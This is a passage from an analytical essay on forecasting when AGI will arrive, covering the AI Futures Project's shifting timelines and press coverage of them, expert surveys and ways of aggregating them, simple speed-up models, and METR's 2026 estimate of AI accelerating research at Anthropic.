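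Despite the note, confusion arose again in January 2026, after the group released an updated model. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. It compared 2027 for autonomous coding with a new estimate in the early 2030s and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence, though it mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) called the forecast a "deadline" and gave 2030 in its subheading.

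The AI Futures Project objected that several news outlets had compared its old mode with its new model's output when every input was at its median value. That output is neither a mode nor a median, and can differ a lot from the median of many runs with varied inputs. The outlets also attributed the output to Kokotajlo, although the website's default settings at the time were Lifland's. Comparing the same statistic for the same person gives smaller changes:

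| | April 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode | 2027 | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | Start of 2035 |

A reader who compared 2027 with 2034 would have thought the forecast had moved by seven years. The group conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or new mode very prominently. It said in a reply under a forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had contacted each publication, and that the only one to respond denied any error.

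In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues brought forward their median forecasts for AI that matches top experts by about a year and a half, which reversed much of Kokotajlo's previous delay. Both changes were small compared with his 80% interval of more than 20 years. Headlines about "delays" and "advances" can make a forecaster look erratic when the probability distribution has barely moved.

### The case for a single date

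Kokotajlo and colleagues had good reasons to make their scenario specific. They argue that telling the whole story makes them notice questions they would otherwise miss, and that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right. They compare the exercise to the US military gaming out a conflict over Taiwan, which is useful even though no real war would follow the script.

The scenario did attract useful criticism. Lifland told AXRP that Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal had found problems in the timelines model published alongside it, and that the team changed the model as a result. Corrections to the model were one reason Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. But these critics were examining the model behind the date, and the team could have published that model under any title. Lifland was disappointed that so few people wrote good alternative scenarios,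 which the team had hoped for.

Whether AGI arrives by a single date is also a weak test of a forecaster. Ord gives about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, while Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts by January 2029. Suppose for simplicity that these are the same milestone and that a reader initially thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right. If January 2029 passes without AGI, the probability that Ord is right rises only to 56%, since 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.72) is 0.56. If AGI does arrive by then, the probability that Kokotajlo is right rises to 74%. An uneventful 2027 would be far too little evidence to dismiss the whole field, though Ord expects some people to do so.

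Dates work better as tests when they come with a probability and earlier milestones. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns Anthropic's prediction into something people can check and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. The author gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wishes it had been more precise and had included intermediate steps. *AI 2027* does include such steps, so its authors can already grade its pace.

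Medians are useful for quick comparisons, especially of one person's views over time. The AI Futures Project traces Kokotajlo's median from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 later that year and 2027 by the end of 2022. The group inferred the 2070 figure from a single probability, 30% by 2040. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Changes this large are informative even without the full probability distributions.

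Comparing different people by their medians is riskier. Someone who expects AGI in 2038 with a standard deviation of three years has the same median as Ord, but puts the chance of arrival by early 2029 well under 1%, while Ord puts it at about 10%. For a government deciding whether to prepare now, that difference matters more than the shared median. Medians can also exaggerate disagreement. Ord points out that in 2023, the probability curves of Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra overlapped a lot despite very different medians.

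Strong evidence can justify a narrow range, and a single date then leaves out little information. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of an Automated Coder in three ways, by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers, and the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo's three results were almost the same, which made him slightly more confident.

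How much more confident he should be depends on whether the methods could all be wrong for the same reason. If each has a typical error of five years and the errors are independent, the average of the three has a typical error of 2.9 years. If the errors are correlated at 0.8, it is 4.7 years, hardly better than using one method. There is reason to suspect a high correlation, because all three methods set the same input in one larger model, and Kokotajlo chose the parameters for each. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but acknowledges that its existing views may have subconsciously biased it.

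His co-author Brendan Halstead moved in the other direction. The model's output for Halstead was a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%. Lifland also pushes his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He did the same in 2025, choosing 2030 for a similar milestone when the model's median was December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth. This is only one case, but it supports keeping a range wider than a model's output.

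### When a wide range is underconfident

A range can also be too wide. A forecaster is *underconfident* if their ranges contain the truth more often than they claim, for example if their 80% intervals contain it 95% of the time. Nobody can check this from a single event such as AGI's arrival, so readers have to judge the width by the reasons for it.

A wide forecast can still be overconfident. Suppose someone who claims to know nothing spreads the probability evenly over the next hundred years. Their 80% interval runs from year 10 to year 90, yet they give only a 3% chance of AGI within three years. That is less than a third of Ord's figure and about a ninth of Kokotajlo's. They would need evidence to be so sure that AGI is not close, and they claim to have none.

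Kokotajlo and Lifland justify their late dates by pointing to slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers in the 2030s. Lifland expects that growth to slow a lot, so if AGI has not arrived by then, each further step will take longer. Without that slowdown, he would forecast significantly earlier dates. Someone confident that investment will keep growing at its present rate should therefore have a narrower curve than Lifland's.

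Forecasters should also expect their ranges to narrow on average as evidence comes in. A member of the AI Futures Project wrote in reply to a reader that the group would be "messing something up" otherwise, but added that the range could easily grow in a particular year. If progress is slower than expected, probability shifts to later dates, where it is spread over more years. Forecasters can therefore reasonably widen their range after disappointing progress, but if it stays equally wide whatever happens, they are probably ignoring evidence.

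Ord gave the same median and almost the same range in an interview recorded in July 2026 as in his essay earlier that year. A few months of stability is little evidence that his forecast will hold, and later evidence could undermine some of his reasons for the late dates. One reason is that AI's recent leaps have mostly been in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each attempt and training can repeat it many times. Most work has no such check. Ord gives the example of an AI that would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before this kind of training taught it to run a profitable one. If AI starts to learn that kind of work as quickly as it learned to code, Ord will lose one of his main reasons for a range that extends a hundred years.

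## What expert surveys show about the spread

A wide range of dates from one forecaster could simply reflect that person's caution. Surveys of many experts show whether such ranges are common and how much the experts disagree.

Researchers have surveyed experts about AI timelines for more than a decade. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that their typical respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Later surveys have used much larger samples and more careful questions, but the dates they report are no closer together.

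### One survey with two dates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. The survey took place in autumn 2023, about a year after the launch of ChatGPT. To keep it short, the team gave each researcher only some of the questions. As a result, 1,714 researchers answered a question about when machines could outperform people at every task (high-level machine intelligence), and 774 answered one about every occupation (full automation of labour).

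| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The team found a 69-year gap between the two 50% dates in 2023, and gaps of more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to economic deployment, but respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The explanation works only if many respondents overlooked that instruction, which Grace and colleagues think is possible.

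The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents reached the question about occupations after estimating when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then naming a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. The team does not know which explanation is right.

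The form of the question also affected the answers. The researchers randomly assigned respondents either to give the number of years until the chance of a milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90%, or to give the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% date was 17 years away in the group that named years and 34 years away in the group that named probabilities. Because the assignment was random, a difference in expertise is very unlikely to explain the gap. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight in the published median of 2047.

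The dates can also move quickly. The median forecast for when AI could do every task moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. Over that same year, the dates for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by only one year on average. Researchers seem to hold their views about distant milestones loosely enough that a modest short-term surprise can shift a long-term date by a decade.

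The next survey in the series, from 2024, is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* by AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads. The subtitle describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the forecast dates have moved earlier again.

People can quote whichever of the two medians they prefer. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) checked 20 works that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates, of which six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both. A sceptical commenter on a forum copy of *The case for AGI by 2030* quoted only the date for occupations, 2116, to argue that AI experts are far more conservative than company leaders.

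### Averaging experts or taking the middle one

Adamczewski also published the raw answers. These are the numbers of years that respondents gave for full automation of labour:

| Chance of full automation | Mean answer | 15th percentile | Median answer | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 508,000 years | 10 years | 40 years | 100 years |
| 50% | 784,000 years | 20 years | 70 years | 200 years |
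| 90% | 1,010,000 years | 35 years | 100 years | 500 years |

The mean answer for a 50% chance is about 784,000 years, although 85% of respondents gave 200 years or less. If about half of the 774 respondents saw this version of the question, a single answer of "300 million years" could account for nearly all of the mean. The percentiles are more informative. Even without the highest and lowest 15% of answers, the longest time given for a 50% chance is ten times the shortest.

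Analysts therefore avoid averaging years. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, and then average the respondents' probabilities for each calendar year. Someone who expects to wait a million years then counts as roughly a 0% for 2050, and has no more influence than someone who expects to wait a thousand. Another method is to take the median probability for each year. Three invented experts show how the results differ:

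| Chance of AGI | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Expert B | 6% | 48% | 90% | 98% |
| Expert C | 0% | 3% | 11% | 30% |
| Average | 22% | 47% | 66% | 76% |
| Median | 6% | 48% | 90% | 98% |

Both methods put the 50% date in the early 2040s, but they give very different ranges. The median curve goes from 10% to 90% in about 30 years. The average curve is already above 10% in 2030 and still below 90% in 2100. Averaging gives the forecast of someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, so it includes their disagreement. The median curve here is Expert B's, and it would stay the same if Expert C became certain that AGI is impossible.

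Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real data. For every milestone he examined, the median curve started below the average curve, later rose above it, and was more concentrated. His preferred analysis uses medians and pools the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, since he regards them as two versions of one question:

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by | Years from 20% to 80% |
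|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 |
| Average, every occupation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 792 |
| Median, both questions pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 |

(His figure of 2110 for occupations differs slightly from the published 2116.)

The last row is an alternative to the other two, not a correction of them. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is the better method, and chose it mainly because it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability. When opinion is polarised, a few people changing their answers can move the median from one extreme to the other. For full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100, many respondents gave probabilities close to 0% and many others gave probabilities close to 100%.

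He is much more confident that a summary should show the range of opinion. In his analysis, the middle half of experts gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103. The published graphs have a narrow band around the average curve that shows how precisely the survey measured the average, but readers could mistake it for the range of opinion. The band became narrower in 2023 because more people took part, although their opinions remained as far apart as before. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

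A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme probabilities. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 1%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger drop makes sense if the second expert has a good reason to be so sure, but the method also gives overconfident people a lot of influence. It fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

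### Forecasting when a panel will agree

A survey about AGI also needs a way to decide later who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), sometimes does this by asking panellists to predict what the panel itself will think at a later date. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting geopolitical events.

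The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
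- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date on the same assumption is 2047.

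The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the conditional figures by 0.8 gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% only around 2057 or 2058. This calculation is rough because the medians of the two questions may come from different people.

The wording also adds a delay, because a system could meet both conditions for some time before most of the panel recognised it. Panellists could disagree over whether it beats professionals in every occupation. The 20% covers the possibilities that AGI arrives after 2100, never arrives, or arrives without convincing the panel.

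A similar question in the first wave, in summer 2025, led to a dispute about what the answers meant. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one as the best match. It then reported the average answer for the rapid scenario, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A panellist who predicts that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario answers "30%" whether 51% or 99% sure of it. Similarly, a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote does not mean he has a 55% chance of winning the election.

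The two numbers can match in special cases. Suppose a volcano will either erupt or not, and every volcanologist will know which. Someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should expect, on average, 51% of volcanologists to report one. But they could also answer 100%, because that is the most likely result, and the institute did not specify whether to give the average or the most likely result. Progress in AI is also less clear-cut than an eruption, so a panellist may expect a split vote even if they are certain what will happen.

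Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the method, saying it lets the institute reward accurate answers to questions that have no objective test. Murphy agreed that the report should have described the results more carefully. By early December 2025, the institute had changed the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids the problem because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel agrees, which is a yes-or-no event.

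Bouchard also argued that the scenarios could push answers towards fast progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Murphy replied that respondents who expected slower progress than this could still choose the slow scenario as the "best match", and that some people thought AI had already reached it. Nobody can tell how large the effect was without a version of the question that uses different scenarios.

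### Uncertainty within experts and between them

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's white paper on LEAP's early results, attributes roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the rest to disagreement between experts.

The law of total variance applies here too, with experts in place of models. If disagreement among experts and the typical expert's own uncertainty each account for half of the variance, the combined forecast has a standard deviation about 1.4 (the square root of 2) times that of a typical expert. One typical expert's range is therefore too narrow, though not drastically. If all the experts agreed on a central date but stayed as unsure as they are now, the combined standard deviation would shrink by only 29%. The white paper came out before the eighth wave, so the shares for AGI's arrival could be different.

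The 2023 survey is at least consistent with this. Among respondents who named years for high-level machine intelligence, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance, which roughly measures a typical researcher's own 80% interval. Answers for a 50% chance ranged from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th. This 43-year spread between researchers is nearly as wide as the typical researcher's own 45-year interval.

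Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their view on the timing of high-level machine intelligence differed from the typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much". If many are unaware of the range of opinion in their field, their forecasts probably don't account for it.

### Whether disagreement calls for a broad forecast

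Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution. Anyone with a narrow range has to believe that the experts outside it are very unlikely to be right. Yet when two equally well-informed people disagree, Ord points out, the other person sees more clearly half the time. The experts also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can fully judge. Ord suggests that combining the 2023 forecast curves of Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil would be a reasonable choice.

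Disagreement is not always a reason for a broad forecast, though. When a thousand people guess the number of sweets in a jar, their guesses vary widely but the average can be very close, because independent errors cancel out. But, as with Kokotajlo's three methods of dating the Automated Coder, averaging leaves any shared error in place:

```
error variance of the average  =  shared  +  individual / n
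```

Suppose 1,000 experts each have a typical individual error of 20 years. With no shared error, their average would typically be wrong by about 0.6 years. If they also had a typical shared error of 10 years, the average would typically be wrong by about 10 years, and surveying another thousand people would hardly help.

AI experts follow the same benchmarks and read the same papers, so they very likely share some errors. Short-term forecasts provide direct evidence of this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts all underestimated AI progress over 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that AI models exceeded most panellists' near-term expectations on benchmarks.

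If experts share an error and nobody knows its direction, the truth could lie outside the whole range of their opinions, which supports Ord's conclusion. But if experts consistently expect progress to be slower than it is, a forecaster should move the dates earlier rather than widen the range in both directions. It is hard to know how far to move them, because experts could underestimate next year's benchmark scores and still be right, or even too optimistic, about how long the remaining obstacles to AGI will take.

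A more serious objection is that the experts may not be equally well informed. Ord's "half the time" applies only to equals, and a forecaster could reasonably give some groups much more weight. Suppose one camp expects AGI in about 4 years, another expects it in about 34, and a forecaster gives the first a weight of w and the second 1 − w. Their disagreement alone then adds a standard deviation of 30 × √(w(1 − w)) years, which is 15 years with equal weights, 9 years with weights of 90% and 10%, and 3 years with 99% and 1%. The forecaster therefore needs to be almost certain which camp to trust to get a narrow forecast.

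The surveys do not justify that much certainty. People inside AI companies have the most direct knowledge of the newest systems, and they expect faster progress than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the US adults said it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less.

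People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and its staff have a stake in its success. A sceptical commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* would treat company leaders' forecasts as weak evidence because of these incentives. Todd's review found that the leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, which is a reason not to dismiss their forecasts entirely.

Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack skill in forecasting. Superforecasters have that skill, but most do not build AI. This difference in expertise does not seem to be the main source of disagreement, because the median AGI dates of LEAP's experts and superforecasters are only three years apart. People with the same kind of expertise disagree much more than that.

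Survey results also depend on who volunteers. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in an earlier open survey gave a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Two years before that survey, Grace and colleagues invited researchers based on their publications and got a median of 2047 for a similar milestone. AI progress between the two surveys may explain some of the gap, but people who seek out an AI forecasting survey probably also expect more from AI than the average researcher does.

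Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from how the questions are asked. Adamczewski notes that, because answers depend so much on wording, purists might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided. If so, the experts disagree less than the raw answers suggest. But this is little reason to narrow the forecast, because a researcher whose 50% date could be 17 or 34 years away depending on the form of the question does not know the date to within a few years.

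Ord's conclusion is therefore stronger than the argument from disagreement alone. Even a reader who ignores the disagreement and adopts one typical expert's forecast will have a range of decades, because most experts are unsure themselves. To get a narrow range, the reader has to pick an unusually confident expert, and needs a good reason to trust that expert over the rest.

New evidence could be such a reason. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, a narrower milestone than AGI, in 2027, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In August, Kokotajlo's forecast had been the earliest in the group, with a 50% chance before 2029. But they work as a team and rely on the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters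 would be.

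## What quantitative models show about the spread

Survey respondents give a date without showing how they reached it. A quantitative model calculates the date from stated inputs, so readers can change an input and see how far the date moves. The AI Futures Project publishes some of the most detailed models of AGI's arrival, and its simplest one has only three inputs.

### From three uncertain numbers to a date

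The model forecasts the Automated Coder from AI's *speed-up*, which is how many times faster an AI company's software engineers work with AI than without it. A speed-up of 1x means that AI makes no difference. The model therefore tracks the speed-up minus 1, and assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a constant pace. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates as a present speed-up of 2x, a required speed-up of 20x and a doubling time of 5 months:

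```
wait  =  doubling time × log2[(speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1)]
      =  5 months × log2(19 / 1)
      =  5 months × 4.25
      =  21 months
```

Twenty-one months from mid-August 2026 is May 2028.

The evidence for these inputs is thin. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Respondents to an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 put the speed-up at 4x on average. Epoch AI, a research group, asked language models to estimate how long 41 engineers' contributions to OpenAI's Codex software would have taken without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the engineers' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats such estimates as an upper limit on the time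 saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

The doubling time comes mainly from two surveys of Anthropic staff, who reported a speed-up of 1.25x with one model and 4x with another seven months later. The speed-up minus 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second model was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly because researchers he respects thought growth was slower. The surveys are also hard to compare because the first figure is a median for the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

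This table shows the arrival date for nine combinations of inputs, with Kokotajlo's estimates in the centre. The required speed-up is 20x throughout.

| Doubling time | Present speed-up 4x | Present speed-up 2x | Present speed-up 1.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | May 2027 | November 2027 | July 2028 |
| 5 months | September 2027 | May 2028 | May 2029 |
| 8 months | May 2028 | June 2029 | January 2031 |

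The earliest date is 12 months before the central one, and the latest is 31 months after it. The range skews later because the model multiplies its inputs. A doubling time of 8 months adds 13 months to the wait, and a present speed-up of 1.2x adds 12. Together they add 31 months, more than their sum of 25, because a lower starting point requires more doublings and each doubling takes longer.

Raising the required speed-up from 20x to 100x delays the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by only a year, to May 2029. But a reader of the August post questioned whether any speed-up of human engineers could show that a company would rather do without them. If AI does 95% of the work instantly and humans have to do the other 5%, the speed-up is 20x, but the company would never finish its software without the humans.

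The group's full model deals with this by tracking the share of coding tasks that AI can do. It assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all of them, because the AI Futures Project considers it unrealistic for humans to stay better at some important ones forever. That assumption seems reasonable, but it means the model gives no weight to the possibility that humans will keep such an advantage, however widely its other inputs vary.

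### Where the late dates come from

The nine dates in the table span less than four years. The forecasts that the three authors published in the same post span decades:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Length of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
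| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |

All three forecasts are for an Automated Coder and assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The authors also used the same full model, which runs many simulations with different input values and collects the resulting dates into a curve. Each author chose their own input ranges and then adjusted their curve by judgement.

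Kokotajlo's and Lifland's 10% dates are within five months of each other and their medians are about two years apart, but their 90% dates are forty years apart.

Much of the late tail comes from the slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers that the AI Futures Project expects in later years. Suppose, for example, that AI advances four steps a year from 2027 to 2030 and one step a year after that. A milestone 8 steps away arrives at the end of 2028, one 16 steps away arrives two years later, at the end of 2030, and one 32 steps away arrives sixteen years after that, at the end of 2046. Forecasters who disagree moderately about how far away the Automated Coder is can therefore differ by decades on the late dates even when they agree on the early ones.

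The three-number model has no such slowdown, because its doubling time is constant. In the full model, AI also speeds up AI research, which shortens the doublings as the Automated Coder approaches. This probably helps explain why Kokotajlo's median in the table is six months earlier than the three-number model's date.

Some coding tasks may also be much harder for AI than the rest. One input in the full model controls whether AI masters the tasks at around the same level of capability or still struggles with a long tail of difficult ones. Lifland suspects that a shortage of good training data, which the model leaves out, will slow progress a little. Halstead considers it plausible that the main obstacle will be AI's judgement and alignment. In that case, the speed-up could grow quickly for a while and then stall, even if technical skill kept improving.

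The data so far provide little evidence about these possibilities, which all concern what happens if the recent trend breaks. An engineer's speed-up in 2026 can be the same whether the remaining tasks are easy or very hard. The late dates therefore depend much more on the forecaster's judgement than the early ones, which depend mostly on measurements of the present.

### The surprise of November 2026

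Less than three months after the August forecasts, METR published evidence that AI was speeding up research far more than the forecasters had expected. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They then compared how fast Anthropic's scores on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks, grew before and after October 2025.

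The scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues used the same figure in their November update. Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had implied a less than 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026.

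The authors then estimated the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
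| Extending Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but they gave only a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

The methods agree fairly well, but they all depend on data about the past year at one company. The first method also discards more than 96% of Kokotajlo's simulations and keeps those with inputs unusual enough to match METR's estimate. If the model was wrong because of its structure, the remaining simulations have the same fault. The result also depends on which facts the simulations have to match. Adding a requirement of 1.2x acceleration in May 2026 moved the arrival date later, because the simulations that matched both figures had slower growth.

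Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, explains why a doubling of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from overall progress to the speed-up of the researchers:

- Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If each contributed half of past progress and only software accelerates, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2). Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
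- Better software comes from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, software progress grows with the square root of labour. Researchers then have to work four to nine times as fast.
- As researchers use up the easier ideas, the same pace takes more work. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to roughly 10x.

Staff at Anthropic report about 12x, which is close, but the calculation is very sensitive to the second step. If software progress grew with labour to the power of 0.3 instead of 0.5, making it 2.5 times as fast would require a 21-fold speed-up. With a power of 0.7, it would require less than a fourfold speed-up. Cotra calls the 10x figure very uncertain, and it covers all of a researcher's work, so it is not directly comparable to Kokotajlo's 2x for coding. But if coding alone had reached 10x by November, the three-number model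 would put the Automated Coder in April 2027.

Other forecasters accepted METR's estimate but drew weaker conclusions. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, moved strongly towards shorter timelines, but he is less confident than the AI Futures Project that progress will keep accelerating once AI does all the research (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). Anthropic's progress roughly doubled without faster growth in its training compute, which counts against the view that extra research labour is nearly useless without more computing power. This doubling does not test the more moderate view that computing power will limit progress to several times today's pace.

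The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he also asks why one report affected people so much when Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing rapid internal progress. This is a fair criticism of anyone who had ignored those statements, but there was some reason to give METR's estimate more weight, because the companies had an interest in making their statements and METR took no payment from Anthropic.

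### What a model's range leaves out

METR's figures show how a stated range can be too narrow. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the uncertainty in one way of analysing the scores, but other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which is outside the interval. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for that lower figure, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

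Outsiders cannot settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. If the true acceleration was nearer 1.4x and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution was about 1.3x, and the August models were less wrong than they seemed.

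An observation to which a model gave less than 4% should still make a forecaster doubt the model. Suppose that in August someone was 95% sure of Kokotajlo's model and gave 5% to the possibility that it badly understated AI's effect on research. If that possibility implied a 30% chance of such an acceleration, then METR's estimate, taken at face value, raises its probability from 5% to 28%:

```
0.05 × 0.30 / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.04)  =  0.28
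```

The model's own curve leaves out that initial 5%. Its simulations vary the inputs but always use the same equations, so the curve omits uncertainty about the equations. In the law of total variance, the missing part is the variance between models.

Changing a model's equations can move its forecast date by more than its whole stated range. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that point. Kokotajlo's 80% interval in August was about three years wide. METR's estimate then suggested that the speed-up before full automation was much larger than the new model allowed, so the revision may have been partly a mistake.

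Smaller choices also shift the forecasts. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. At that time the model extrapolated AI's *time horizon*, the length of the coding tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute part of the change to new data. But Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because a new AI model impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that judgement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

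The previous model, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, also extrapolated time horizons. It forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder" that could do an AI company's coding work 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The blogger titotal examined its equations in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Part of the dispute was whether time horizons would grow *superexponentially*, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

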